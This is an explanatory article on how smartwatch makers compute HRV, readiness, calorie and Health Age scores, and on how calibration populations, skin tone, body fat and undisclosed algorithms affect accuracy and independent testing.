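Even an exact weight would not let anyone recompute the score, because the ratings depend on a personal baseline. Polar compares each night with the previous 28 days, while Fitbit also uses the past week. Suppose a man's HRV was 60 ms for three weeks and has been 50 ms for the past seven nights. Last night's 50 is normal compared with his seven-day average, but 13 percent below his 28-day average of 57.5. Either baseline is defensible, but one watch could rate him as recovered and another as tired.

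Few makers offer any test of their composite score. Polar and Oura document some of the parts, such as sleep detection, but not the combined score. In its white paper, Polar concedes that there is no gold standard for recovery and refers instead to current science on stress and recovery, without citing any studies.

### One night, several values of HRV

HRV is an input to nearly all these scores, but the makers do not measure it in the same way. Most of them use RMSSD and take it from different parts of the night:

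| Maker | When it measures HRV |
|---|---|
| Fitbit | The longest sleep of more than three hours in the past 24 |
| Garmin, Oura | The whole sleep, averaged over five-minute stretches |
| Polar | Four hours, starting 30 minutes after the wearer falls asleep |
| WHOOP | Mostly the last period of deep sleep |
| Coros | A manual reading, preferably between 4 and 10 in the morning |
| Samsung | Not specified (nor is the formula) |

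Suppose a sleeper's RMSSD averages 40, 42, 44, 46, 52, 56, 60 and 60 ms over eight successive hours. The average for the whole night is 50 ms, but Polar's four hours give 44.5 ms. If the last deep sleep came in the sixth hour, a figure based on that hour alone would be 56 ms. WHOOP's method also requires the device to identify deep sleep, which wrist devices are not good at.

Polar and Oura disclose which hours their heart rate variability (HRV) figures cover, which is useful even without the rest of the formula. Someone who switches from a Polar watch to an Oura ring and sees a higher HRV can at least find out that the two figures cover different hours.

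Apple's watches have used a different formula, SDNN. Apple (2024) explains in *Using Apple Watch to measure heart rate, calorimetry, and activity* that the watches calculate it from short recordings made while the wearer is still. The watch attempts a recording every four hours by default, and every 15 minutes if the owner turns on AFib History, a feature for people with the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation.

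That setting can apparently change the HRV figure a good deal. In a comment on the5krunner's *Apple Watch 12 heart rate white paper* (2026), a critique on a sports-watch blog, the developer of a heart-data app reported averages over the same period of 59.5 ms from the default checks and 82.5 ms from the more frequent AFib History checks. These are one person's readings, and perhaps more of the AFib History checks fell at night. Still, a researcher who did not ask about the setting could mistake its effect for a difference between two people's hearts.

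### The market for HRV apps

Many phone apps also calculate HRV. JMIR's *Decoding Heart Rate Variability Apps* summarizes a 2026 JMIR Cardio survey of them by Eline de Jager and colleagues at University College Dublin. The researchers found 206 eligible apps in Apple's and Google's app stores and checked the store listings, the developers' disclosures and the science the developers cited. For 113 apps (54.9 percent), they found too little public information about the technical protocol, the length of the measurement or the scientific basis.

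Of the apps analysed, 56.8 percent use PPG, with either a wearable or the phone's camera as the sensor. Few require a particular posture or recording conditions, although HRV changes when a person stands up. A readiness or recovery score is offered by 86 percent of the apps, mostly calculated by an undisclosed algorithm without peer-reviewed validation.

The 54.9 percent figure describes what developers publish. It is not a failure rate, because a developer may follow a sound protocol without mentioning it. Some of the missing information, such as how long an app takes to measure, can hardly be a trade secret, since anyone can time it. So neglect probably explains part of the gap.

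### Apple's paper on heart rate and calories

Apple's 2024 paper gives much more than a list of inputs, at least for heart rate. Apple developed and tested its workout algorithm on more than 100,000 exercise sessions, with a chest strap or ECG as the reference. The published results come from people whose data the company had not used to train the model. Apple disclosed that accuracy was lower outside the laboratory, with 87 percent of readings within 5 beats per minute of the reference in everyday walking, compared with 96 percent on a laboratory treadmill. The paper also gives the share of time for which the watch produced any reading (91 percent in everyday walking), which matters because the software withholds readings it classifies as unreliable.

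The paper also shows why the algorithm version belongs on the list. The company ran the same light signals, from 480 people over 21,000 hours, through two versions of its background heart rate software. Version 1, which runs on the Series 4, Series 5 and SE, was within 5 beats of the reference 72 percent of the time. Version 2, which runs on the Series 6 and later, was that close 89 percent of the time. Because the signals were the same, the software accounts for the whole difference.

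The calorie chapter is less complete, but it does give the order of the calculation. A machine-learning model first identifies the activity from the wearer's movements. The activity determines which model estimates the effort in METs, using the wearer's estimated aerobic fitness and signals such as heart rate, motion, slope and speed. A separate model estimates resting METs from the wearer's profile and current activity. The software then converts METs to calories with the same multiplication as in the invented 210-calorie walk, and subtracts the resting part to get active calories. The chapter does not disclose how the watch would arrive at the 4 METs used in that example.

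Apple also lists which kinds of input each workout uses, from two for rowing to seven for walking outdoors. It states that in workouts that have no validated model of their own and do not consist mainly of walking or running, a wearer who is moving gets credit for at least the calories of a brisk walk. This rule may therefore overstate the calories burned by anyone exercising more gently.

The chapter contains no equation for resting METs and none of the coefficients or thresholds in the activity models, so nobody could repeat the calculation from it. Unlike the background heart-rate algorithm, the calorie algorithms have no version numbers. The company does publish errors against laboratory measurements of oxygen use, for 11 groups of activities. These are eight of them, starting with the one where individual errors spread least:

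| Activity | Standard deviation | Average error | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running, hiking | 9% | 0% | 130 |
| Outdoor cycling | 13% | +5% | 298 |
| Indoor cycling, interval training, cross-country skiing | 14% | −2% | 218 |
| Rowing | 15% | −2% | 100 |
| Outdoor wheelchair | 16% | −1% | 130 |
| Strength training, core training, Pilates | 17% | +2% | 53 |
| Swimming | 20% | +5% | 151 |
| Yoga, cooldown, tai chi | 20% | +3% | 43 |

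The average errors are close to zero, but the standard deviations show that individual errors are often large. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of the swimming figures lie between 34 percent too low and 44 percent too high. For walking and running, the same assumption implies a MAPE of about 7 percent, which is better than the independent tests reviewed by Lepley and colleagues suggest. Some of the gap may arise because the company's figures apply when wearers follow its advice on fit, settings and calibration.

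The chapter does not break down the calorie results by sex, age, weight or skin colour, or describe the validation groups in these terms. It is also unclear whether N counts people or sessions. Wheelchair users are the only group of people with their own row, and their errors are spread almost twice as widely as those for walking and running. The chapter gives no error figure for calories counted outside workouts, which make up much of the daily total that many owners see.

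Apple has at least some of the data needed to break its results down further. It lists skin tone as a variable in all six kinds of study it used to validate the heart sensor but publishes no results by skin tone. It does report the accuracy of its beat timing by heart rhythm. In normal rhythm, 99.6 percent of pulse rates were within 5 beats of the ECG, compared with 97 percent in permanent or persistent atrial fibrillation. In a paper on sleep stages, Apple (2025) gives the race and ethnicity of the 858 people whose recordings it used to develop its algorithm and the 166 whose recordings it used to validate it.

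### Apple's readiness score

Apple entered the market for readiness scores in September 2026, with the Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. Its score runs from 0 to 10, changes during the day and comes with one of four recommendations, from "Recover" to "Go For It". Apple (2026) names recent activity, vitals and the sleep score as inputs in its announcement of the health features. In a release about the Series 12 dated the same day, Apple (2026) adds training load.

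It is also not entirely clear what "vitals" includes. Keverenge (2026), in *Apple's new watches borrow one of Fitbit and Oura's smartest health features*, lists sleep duration, blood oxygen, HRV, respiratory rate and resting heart rate. Apple also lists wrist temperature on its support page for the Vitals app, and explains that HRV replaces sleep duration on the new watches. It is uncertain whether the readiness score uses everything in that app.

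Some of the inputs are also scores, and Apple has explained parts of them elsewhere. Apple's user guide describes the sleep score as a combination of sleep length, bedtime consistency and interruptions. According to the5krunner's *How Apple Watch's Sleep Score Is Calculated* (2025), outsiders largely understand that calculation, and the sleep researcher Rob ter Horst has partly validated it. Training load multiplies a workout's effort by its duration and compares the last seven days with the previous 28. Apple estimates effort from heart rate and other data, using a model trained on about 70,000 workouts. A heart-rate error could therefore affect the readiness score twice, through training load and through vitals.

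Apple's documents cover the six items very unevenly from one feature to the next:

| Item | Background heart rate (2024) | Workout calories (2024) | Readiness (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Infrared light and motion | Listed for each workout type | Four named, not all in both releases |
| How measured | About every five minutes, when still | Described in general terms | Partly, in documents about the inputs |
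| Weights or model | Machine learning, no details | Order of steps, no constants | None |
| Calibration population | More than 1,000 people, including the test group | Not described | A named study, no numbers |
| Version | 1 or 2, by watch model | None | None |
| Validation | 480 people | 11 groups of activities | None |

The study in the last column is the Apple Heart and Movement Study. Apple developed the readiness algorithm using data from the study, together with exercise scientists and physicians at the company. pharmaphorum's *Paper gives hint of Apple's thinking on AI and health* describes an earlier model trained on data from 162,000 of the study's participants and tested on 57 tasks, such as detecting pregnancy. Researchers can check the answers to those tasks, but Apple has not explained what the readiness algorithm learned to predict.

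Apple could hardly validate its readiness score without first deciding what users are meant to be ready for. Cult of Mac's *Are Apple Watch’s new readiness and Health Age metrics scientific?* points out that attempting a personal best in the gym, giving a presentation and sitting at a desk all day are very different things to be ready for. Garmin makes a narrower claim, about training, and warns users to consider how they feel as well. A researcher could test that claim by comparing morning scores with running times from the same day. Apple's description of readiness as users' "capacity to take on their day" suggests no such test.

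The lack of a reference method may explain these omissions better than a general preference for secrecy. Apple could compare its sleep stages with polysomnography. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) covers a feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure, which doctors can check with a cuff. The algorithm examines light signals over 30 days, and Apple developed it with data from more than 100,000 participants. Legal duties probably play a part too, since a warning about a disease faces stricter rules than a wellness score. But neither reason prevents Apple from publishing the readiness score's weights or the number of people whose data it is based on.

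Apple did publish a large validation of heart rate alongside the new watches. Apple (2026) enrolled 1,460 people and analysed data from 1,254, who wore an Apple Watch, rival devices and a chest strap. Apple's watch was more accurate overall than all six rivals. The paper reports that 35 percent of participants were women, the average age was 39, and 20 percent had skin in the two darkest categories of the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. It breaks the results down only by activity, though, so readers can't tell whether the watch was as accurate on dark skin as on light. It also gives only the difference between Apple's error and each rival's, so readers can't tell how large either error was.

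The blogger behind the5krunner calls it one of the best-designed manufacturer studies in the industry, but notes that it includes no HRV or overnight data. Readiness needs seven nights with at least four hours' sleep to establish a baseline. The blogger goes too far in claiming that readiness depends entirely on HRV, since Apple names other inputs. The central point holds, however, because an accurate pulse does not guarantee an accurate HRV. If a heart beats exactly every 1,000 ms and a watch alternately records the intervals as 1,020 and 980 ms, the pulse is a correct 60 beats per minute, but the RMSSD is 40 ms when it should be zero.

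The new watches also provide two kinds of HRV, called "recovery" and "overall", and the announcement gives no formula for either. In 2024 Apple wrote that it stored the beat intervals alongside each SDNN value, so others could calculate RMSSD from them. The app developer who compared the two schedules found no beat intervals with the new recovery readings. If other users find the same, Apple has become less open about HRV just as it has begun using it in a score.

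During the heart-rate study, Apple had to guess what one of Samsung's figures meant. Samsung's exported background data included a heart-rate value for each period, with no explanation of how the software had derived it. Apple compared this value with the chest strap's reading at the start of the period, its reading at the end and its average over the period. Apple treated the value as an average because that fitted best.

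### Health Age

Apple announced Health Age on the same day as readiness. It compares a person's measurements with their actual age and is part of a redesigned Health app due in late 2026, which MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign* describes as still in testing. Apple says the algorithm "can factor in" VO₂ max (maximal oxygen uptake), resting heart rate, sleep and HRV. Users can add laboratory results for blood sugar and cholesterol. Apple describes the result as "informed by the best available science" but does not cite that science.

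Any score of this kind needs a comparison population to establish what is typical at each age. Suppose that average VO₂ max is 55 − 0.4 × age in one population and 60 − 0.4 × age in a fitter one. A person with a VO₂ max of 40 would match the average for age 37.5 in the first population and age 50 in the second. A measurement error of 5 percent, which is at the low end for watches, would shift that person's result by another five years. A score with several inputs would be less sensitive to an error in any one of them, but how much less depends on the weights.

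T3's *Apple Watch just got a major longevity upgrade with Health Age* lists similar products, including Garmin's Fitness Age, Oura's Cardiovascular Age and Whoop Age. One person could get a different age from each without any change in their body. Cult of Mac objects to Apple's promise to show "exactly" which factors add or remove years. The objection is fair because the number of years a poor night's sleep adds depends on the comparison population, which Apple has not named.

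## Why does it matter whose bodies the algorithm was calibrated on?

Health Age depends on a comparison population, and so does every formula that engineers fit to data, though less visibly. A coefficient in a calorie or body-fat formula is a kind of average of how two quantities were related in the people the engineers measured. If the two are related differently in another person's body, the formula will give that person a wrong number, even if the engineers fitted it perfectly.

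### A calorie formula fitted on lean adults

Suppose a company measures four lean cyclists in a laboratory. In this invented world, the energy a person burns depends only on pulse and fat-free mass:

calories per minute = fat-free mass × (pulse − 60) / 600

The company doesn't know this rule, and its watch can't measure fat-free mass. So its engineers look for a formula that uses weight, which the owner can type in.

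| Cyclist | Weight | Fat-free mass | Pulse | Calories per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 kg | 48 kg | 110 | 4.0 |
| B | 70 kg | 56 kg | 120 | 5.6 |
| C | 80 kg | 64 kg | 120 | 6.4 |
| D | 90 kg | 72 kg | 135 | 9.0 |

All four cyclists have 20 percent body fat, so the formula weight × (pulse − 60) / 750 matches every measurement exactly. The company then sells a watch to a woman who weighs 80 kg and rides at a pulse of 120, just like cyclist C, but has 40 percent body fat. With 48 kg of fat-free mass, she burns 4.8 calories a minute. The watch shows 6.4, a third too high. After 45 minutes, it shows a total of 288 calories instead of 216.

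The company could not have detected the problem from its own data. Fat made up the same share of every cyclist's weight, so weight was a perfect substitute for fat-free mass. Asking the cyclists for their body fat would not have helped, because a regression cannot estimate the effect of something that never varies. Real calibration groups vary more than this one, but a formula's results are still guesses for anyone outside the range of people it was calibrated on.

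Calorie errors on watches vary with the wearer's build and sex. In *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2026) pooled the findings of 42 earlier reviews. One of these reviews put the Apple Watch's mean percentage error for calories between 14 and 211 percent, with larger errors in men and at higher body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height). It also reported that the watch overestimated energy use in women and underestimated it in men. This pattern could come from a mismatch between the calibration population and the wearers, or from a poor motion signal. Kaplan and colleagues ran their search in early 2023, so the results mostly concern older models.

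### Missing, outnumbered or hard to measure

The invented company never measured anyone like its customer, but measuring a few such people might not have helped her much. Suppose it had tested 100 people, all weighing 80 kg and riding at a pulse of 120, and that 95 of them had 20 percent body fat and five had 40 percent. A formula that uses only weight and pulse must give all 100 the same number. If that number is the group's average, 6.32 calories a minute, it is about 1 percent too low for the lean riders and 32 percent too high for the other five. The mean error across the group is under 3 percent, so the company could truthfully advertise a mixed sample and a small error.

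Equal numbers of each build would only spread the error across both groups. With 50 riders of each, the average would be 5.6, which is 12.5 percent too low for one group and 17 percent too high for the other. To be right for both, the formula must include a measure that differs between them, such as body fat, and be calibrated on enough people of each build to estimate its effect.

A weak sensor signal needs a different remedy. If one wearer's skin returns a pulse wave half as tall as another's, a wobble from arm movement that is 30 percent as tall as the stronger wave is 60 percent as tall as the weaker one, and the software may count it as a heartbeat. Calibrating the software on more people with the same kind of skin may help it interpret weak signals, but it can't recover beats that are lost in the noise. Recovering those takes a brighter light, another colour of light or a snugger fit.

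These faults look alike from outside, because each shows up as a larger error in one group. A researcher who finds such an error in a closed product can't tell whether the company should recruit more people, add an input or redesign the sensor.

### An open algorithm for people with obesity

People with obesity differ from leaner people in gait, preferred walking speed and resting energy use, so a formula that estimates calories from movement in one group may not work for the other. *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm* (Wei, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists at Northwestern University and elsewhere built a calorie algorithm using data from the kind of people the invented company left out. They recruited 17 women and 10 men with a BMI of at least 30, averaging about 38 for the women and 36 for the men.

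Each participant wore a Fossil Sport smartwatch on the dominant wrist and a laboratory breathing mask for the reference measurement. They went through 12 activities of five minutes each, from lying down and typing to sweeping, squats and a step test. The algorithm uses the watch's accelerometer and gyroscope but not its light sensor, and it works in two stages:

1. A classifier decides whether the person is sedentary. If so, the algorithm assigns 1 MET, the resting rate.
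2. Otherwise, a second model estimates the METs from the strength and rhythm of the movement, together with age, sex, weight, height and BMI.

The classifier recognized only about 63 percent of the sedentary periods, because people move their hands while sitting. Wei and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the second stage can still return a low value.

To test the algorithm, they trained it on all the participants but one, predicted that person's METs, and repeated this for each participant in turn. They report the root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging and so gives large ones extra weight. It was about 0.28 METs when the algorithm analysed 60 seconds of movement at a time, or 28 calories an hour for someone who weighs 100 kg. The comparison covered 11 published research algorithms, each at the time window for which its designers had intended it.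 Seven of them show the range:

| Existing algorithm | Worn on | Its error (METs) | New algorithm, same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouter | Hip | 0.515 | 0.316 |
| Freedson | Hip | 0.388 | 0.281 |
| Staudenmayer | Wrist | 0.386 | 0.326 |
| Hildebrand (linear) | Wrist | 0.384 | 0.281 |
| Lyden | Hip | 0.335 | 0.310 |
| Kerr | Hip | 0.317 | 0.281 |
| Ray | Hip | 0.301 | 0.333 |

Only Ray's did better than the new algorithm at its own window, and the difference from Lyden's was not statistically significant.

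Wei and colleagues retrained the older algorithms on the same participants before comparing them, although researchers had validated most of them on people without obesity. All 12 had therefore been trained on people with obesity, so the differences must come from something other than the calibration population, such as the model's design or where people wore the sensor. Wei and colleagues suggest that the longer time window helped. To isolate the effect of the calibration population, someone would have to train one model twice, once on lean people and once on people with obesity, and test both versions on new people with obesity.

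The team also sent 25 other people home for two days with the watch, a hip sensor and a chest camera, and obtained usable data from 19. The paper reports that about 95 percent of the minutes fell within 1.96 standard deviations of the average difference between the new algorithm and Kerr's. About 95 percent of any bell-shaped set of differences falls within that range, however large the differences are, so the figure doesn't show that the two algorithms agree closely. The camera footage is more informative, because it shows that the algorithm read too low when people walked with a phone held to one ear and too high when they sat scrolling. More varied recruitment would not fix these errors, because a wrist sensor measures only the wrist's movement.

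The study is small, and Wei and colleagues warn that the test conditions may have favoured their own method. They did not compare it with the calorie estimates of Apple, Fitbit or any other brand, so the study does not show that a shop-bought watch does worse. Other researchers can get the method's software and data, which sets it apart from the commercial products. Anyone who doubts that it suits older people, for instance, can look up the participants' ages and retrain it.

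### Skin tone and green light

The best-known worry about calibration concerns skin colour. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs green light before much of it reaches the blood. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, cite computer simulations in which the pulsing part of the returned light, relative to the steady part, fell by up to 15 percent between the lightest and darkest skin types, and by more than 60 percent between normal weight and severe obesity. If these figures are right, body fat may weaken the signal much more than pigment does.

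A weaker signal can still give the correct pulse, because the peaks of the wave arrive at the same moments even if each one is 15 percent lower. It is more likely to distort blood oxygen readings, which the device calculates from the amount of light that returns. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference and cites a hospital study in which oximeters read about 1 percent too high in patients with darker skin.

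Direct tests of pulse accuracy have produced mixed results for years. In *Can Wearables Keep Up With Us?*, Bent and Dunn describe a 2020 study from their laboratory at Duke University that compared six devices with an ECG. The 53 participants were spread about evenly over the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how easily it burns and tans. Accuracy depended on the device and fell by about 30 percent between sitting and walking. The researchers found no significant effect of skin tone and presented this as "debunking" the speculation that there was one.

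That claim was too strong for a study with about nine people of each skin type, since a small sample can easily miss a moderate difference. *Effect of skin color on optical properties* (2024), a review of optical medical devices, reports that the sleep researcher Peter Colvonen and colleagues objected for this reason and because Fitzpatrick typing is inaccurate. Mulholland and colleagues summarize a systematic review of ten studies, of which four found no difference, four found lower accuracy on darker skin and two had mixed results.

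To address the complaint about Fitzpatrick types, Mulholland and colleagues measured skin pigment with a colorimeter, an instrument that can cost over $20,000. Their 28 healthy volunteers, 10 of whom had dark skin by this measure, wore an Apple Watch Series 8, a Garmin vivosmart 5 and a SlateSafety armband made for monitoring workers while they rested, cycled for 40 minutes and recovered. A chest strap provided the reference heart rate. Pigment did not predict the size of the error on the Apple or Garmin watch. On the armband, the error was only about one beat per minute larger for the darkest skin than for the lightest.

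The missing data are less reassuring. People with dark skin were 36 percent of the participants but accounted for 85 percent of the armband's missing data. The armband lost 20 percent of its data overall, and everyone followed the same protocol, so it must have lost nearly half of the readings from people with dark skin and about 5 percent of everyone else's. The Apple Watch lost only 2 percent of its data without explanation, half of it from people with dark skin, and the Garmin showed no such imbalance. On all three devices, more than half of the wildly wrong readings also came from people with dark skin.

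A missing reading does not count as an error in this kind of analysis, and the researchers removed the wildly wrong readings (1 to 3 percent of the data) before testing for an effect of pigment. They acknowledge that removing them may have contributed to the finding of no effect. A watch that doesn't display doubtful readings could look equally accurate on all skin while giving some wearers far fewer readings. Companies that publish accuracy by skin tone should therefore also publish how often the device gave a reading for each tone.

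The 2026 study by Kostrna and colleagues had the opposite problem. It measured a difference, but in too few people. They tested four watches on 58 Hispanic adults, and later used the same approach for *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*. The mean percentage error for pulse was 4.5 percent in people with type V skin (brown), compared with 2.9 percent for type III and 2.7 percent for type IV. At a pulse of 120, that is an error of about five beats instead of three. But only four of the 58 had type V skin, none had type VI, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. With so few people, one loose strap could change the result, so Kostrna and colleagues call the finding provisional.

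Secondary accounts also need to be read with care. In *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, Asif, AlSaafeen and colleagues (2025) write that the Duke study found errors above 20 percent when people with darker skin were cycling. In their own account, the Duke researchers mention resting, walking and typing but not cycling, and report no significant effect of skin tone.

A good recent watch probably measures the pulse about as well on dark skin as on light skin when the wearer is resting or cycling steadily. The evidence is much thinner for running and other activities that swing the arm. Mulholland and colleagues cite two studies that found larger errors on darker skin in such activities, but one did not report the supporting data and the other described the effect as negligible. The conclusion about the pulse does not extend to HRV.

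### Who takes part in the tests

Makers seldom describe their calibration populations, so reviewers can only count the people in published validation studies. *The Representation of Different Populations* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, 2026) does this for 186 studies with 8,786 participants, looking at sex, age, BMI and skin tone, all of which can affect the light signal. It does not estimate how much each characteristic changes the accuracy, which the reviewers say remains largely unclear.

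Many studies left out information needed for such an estimate. Nearly all gave participants' age and sex, but only 54 percent gave BMI and 19 percent gave skin type. When a study didn't give a group's share, Schipper and colleagues estimated it from the reported average and standard deviation, assuming a bell curve. They suspect that this overstates the number of older people, people with obesity and people with dark skin.

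Even so, the median share was zero for people over 65, people with obesity and each of the two darkest skin types, so at least half of the studies with usable data on each group included nobody from it. The median study had 30 participants, so one person would have made up about 3 percent.

The totals look better for age and weight, with about 20 percent of participants over 65 and 14 percent with obesity. But 97 percent of the older participants were in studies of patients, many of whom had heart or lung disease. By the review's estimates, only about 43 of the 6,367 people in the age analysis were older adults in studies of the general population. A healthy 70-year-old who buys a watch for hiking is therefore in one of the least tested groups.

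Whether a group counts as underrepresented depends on the purpose of the study. Schipper and colleagues used equal numbers as their benchmark, or 25 percent for each of the four BMI groups. By that standard, underweight people are scarce, with a median of 3 percent. But they make up only 1.6 percent of the general population, so 3 percent is enough for a study of how well a watch works for the average buyer. Equal groups are better for finding out whether the watch works worse for one group than for another.

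Thirty-one studies deliberately excluded older adults, probably because the tests included vigorous exercise. No study excluded anyone for their skin tone, so the shortage of dark-skinned participants must have other causes, perhaps including where researchers recruit. Over a quarter of the studies whose recruitment is known recruited only from a university or research group.

Combinations of characteristics are even harder to study. The simulations that Kostrna and colleagues cite predict the weakest signal in people who have both very dark skin and severe obesity. Schipper and colleagues wanted to count these combinations but could not, because the studies report each characteristic separately.

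### Adjusting readings by race

If a device gives wrong readings for one group, a company could add a correction for that group. Medicine has used such corrections for race, but *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* (Merid and Volpe, 2023) argues that it should stop. The paper describes race as a social category whose boundaries change with time and place. A formula with a fixed factor for Black patients treats race as a biological quantity. It also treats an average difference between groups as innate, when the cause may be pollution, work or poor medical care.

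The spirometer, which measures lung function, shows how a race correction can do harm. In the 1970s, physicians adopted one to explain differences between Black and White asbestos workers. If job conditions have weakened a Black worker's lungs, a correction that lowers the expected value for Black people makes the damage look normal.

The same thing can happen with kidney function, which laboratories estimate from a waste product in the blood. According to Merid and Volpe, the race correction for this estimate came from small samples of Black patients. Suppose the correction multiplies the estimate by 1.2, and doctors refer patients to a specialist when the result falls below 60. A patient whose estimate is 52 before the correction gets a result of 62 and no referral. The correction may be right on average for the people in the original samples and still be wrong for this patient.

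Merid and Volpe extend the argument to watches that look for atrial fibrillation, although they do not identify one that has users enter their race. They say that when companies leave darker-skinned people out of development and testing, doctors have to make allowances for the readings afterwards, which amounts to a hidden race correction. In NC State's *How a Failure to Understand Race Leads to Flawed Health Tech* (2023), Volpe says the exclusion itself "can be a less visible form of race correction".

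This stretches the term a long way. A race correction assumes a bodily difference that may not exist, but skin colour is a real difference, and a sensor tested only on light skin ignores it. Merid and Volpe also describe light sensors as "notoriously poor" on darker skin, a stronger claim than the pulse studies support. But their complaint about testing is valid even if the sensors work well. They point out that the Fitbit Heart Study, a large trial of the company's atrial fibrillation detector, checked whether its results held across age groups but not across racial groups.

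Group terms can also be justified statistically. If a relation differs between groups, a formula without a group term gives the smaller group a number that suits the larger one, as happened to the five riders among the 95. The best of the body-fat equations for young children described earlier included ethnicity as an input, and it may well be more accurate as a result. But the term doesn't explain why the children differ, so nobody can tell whether it will hold for children who grow up in other conditions.

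A device with a light sensor can avoid this dilemma by measuring the wearer's skin colour or the light that the skin returns. Mulholland and colleagues cite a study that improved a wrist device's oxygen readings by correcting for measured skin colour. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* (2024) suggests adjusting the power of the lights until the same amount of light returns from everyone's skin. Neither method requires data on the wearer's race, and both can treat two people of the same race differently if their skin differs. However, a correction for skin colour is still a fitted formula, so it will work on very dark skin only if the calibration population included enough people with very dark skin.

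## Why does secrecy obstruct independent investigation?

A researcher can show that a watch gives wrong readings and still be unable to find out why. The invented cyclist who weighs 80 kg and has 40 percent body fat sees 6.4 calories a minute instead of 4.8 because the company based its formula on weight. If the company had used the correct formula, based on fat-free mass, but the light sensor had misread her pulse of 120 as 140, the watch would show 48 × (140 − 60) / 600, which is also 6.4. A researcher who saw only that reading could not tell which error had caused it.

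The algorithm may also change during an investigation. Companies update their software, often without describing what they changed, so a two-year study may measure its participants with two or three different formulas.

### Ten minutes of cycling with four watches

Kostrna and colleagues at Florida International University published a test of calorie estimates in *PLOS ONE* in July 2026. They recruited 58 Hispanic adults, 31 women and 27 men, with an average age of 23. To cover a range of builds, they included 33 people with a BMI below 30 (average 24) and 25 with a BMI of 30 or above (average 37).

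Each participant wore an Apple Watch Series 8, a Fitbit Sense 2, a Garmin Forerunner 955 and a Samsung Galaxy Watch 5, two on each wrist, in randomly assigned positions. All four watches had the same age, sex, height and weight in their profiles. The reference method was indirect calorimetry, the usual breathing-mask measurement, with a portable analyser.

The participants sat still for five minutes, pedalled a recumbent exercise bike for ten, and sat still for another five. While pedalling, they alternated between two minutes of moderate effort and two of vigorous effort. The researchers adjusted the resistance to keep each person's pulse in a target range, which for a 23-year-old was about 123 to 146 beats per minute in the moderate stretches and 148 to 182 in the vigorous ones. The watches ran in indoor cycling mode for the full 20 minutes.

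| Watch | Readings analysed | Bias (calories) | Standard deviation | Mean size of error (calories) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 52 | +21.6 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 36% |
| Fitbit | 44 | +3.1 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 32% |
| Garmin | 51 | +68.6 | 55.9 | 71.5 | 78% |
| Samsung | 50 | +56.8 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 66% |

Comparing the errors in calories with the errors in percent suggests that people burned about 90 calories in a typical session. The average Garmin reading was therefore close to 160. The total was small because half of the session was rest. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the percentage errors look worse than they would after an hour's ride.

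The error grew with body fat on all four watches. It rose most steeply on the Fitbit and the Garmin as a percentage, and on the Garmin and the Samsung in calories. It rose least steeply on the Apple Watch by both measures. In FIU News' *The higher your body fat percentage, the less accurate your smartwatch* (2026), Jason Kostrna writes that the strength of this relationship surprised the team, and that errors on some watches reached 50 to 100 percent or more in people with higher body fat.

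Some numbers in the text of the study do not match its table. The text gives the mean size of the error as roughly 80 to 110 calories, but the table gives 31 to 71. The text also gives median percentage errors of about 15 to 25 percent, which Kostrna repeats in the news article. A few very wrong readings can leave the median far below the mean, but the team's statistical model, which reduces the influence of such readings, still estimates the error for a person of average body fat at 48 calories on the Garmin and 41 on the Samsung, or about half the energy used in the session. The table is probably more accurate, and 15 to 25 percent seems too low for at least two of the watches.

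The Fitbit's small bias depends on the exclusion of seven readings, about 13 percent of that watch's sessions. Before the analysis, the researchers removed every reading of 1 calorie or less and every reading above 450 percent of the laboratory value. They had planned to remove outliers but chose these limits only after looking at the data. With the seven readings included, the Fitbit's bias rises from 3 calories to 129, the worst of the four. To move the average that far, those readings must have been about 900 calories too high on average, for a session that burned about 90.

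Whether it was right to remove these readings depends on what caused them. If the watch failed to close an earlier workout, for example, they have little to do with the calorie formula. If the formula produced them, they are the kind of error the study set out to measure. Kostrna and colleagues sensibly published the results with and without them, but only Google could find out which result answers the study's question.

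Skin type made no measurable difference to the calorie error, but the study included so few people with dark skin that this is weak evidence about them. The team tried to measure skin colour with two instruments but judged both sets of readings unreliable, so it used participants' own answers to the Fitzpatrick questions.

### Six explanations for the same error

Kostrna and colleagues suggest that the companies calibrated their formulas mostly on lean people. That is plausible, but at least five other faults could make calorie readings too high or make the error grow with body fat.

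| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The watch misreads the pulse | The watches with the worst pulse readings have the worst calorie readings |
| Wrist movement disturbs the sensors | Errors shrink when the hands stay still |
| The company calibrated the formula on lean people | Lean riders get accurate figures, and the error grows with distance from that group |
| The formula uses weight in place of fat-free mass | At the same weight, riders with more fat get higher errors than muscular riders, even if the calibration population included every build |
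| The watch does not know the rider's fitness | Errors shrink once the watch has recorded several workouts |
| The watch and the laboratory treat resting energy differently | The gap grows with body weight and appears even while the rider sits still |

Misread pulses were probably not the main cause of the calorie errors. In their heart-rate study, Kostrna and colleagues compared the same watches with a chest strap, using the same 58 people and the same ride. The mean error was 2.5 beats per minute for the Apple Watch, 2.9 for the Garmin, 3.4 for the Samsung and 3.9 for the Fitbit. Although the Fitbit had the least accurate pulse readings, it had the smallest calorie error, at least after the exclusions. The Garmin had the largest calorie error even though its pulse readings were the second most accurate.

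The pulse errors are also too small to turn 90 calories into the Garmin's 159. In the invented formula, calories rise in proportion to pulse minus 60, so at a pulse of 140, a reading 4 beats too high adds 4/80, or 5 percent, to the calories. To reach 159, the watch would have to read about 61 beats too high and display a pulse of about 201. A company's real formula may respond more strongly to pulse, but hardly ten times as strongly.

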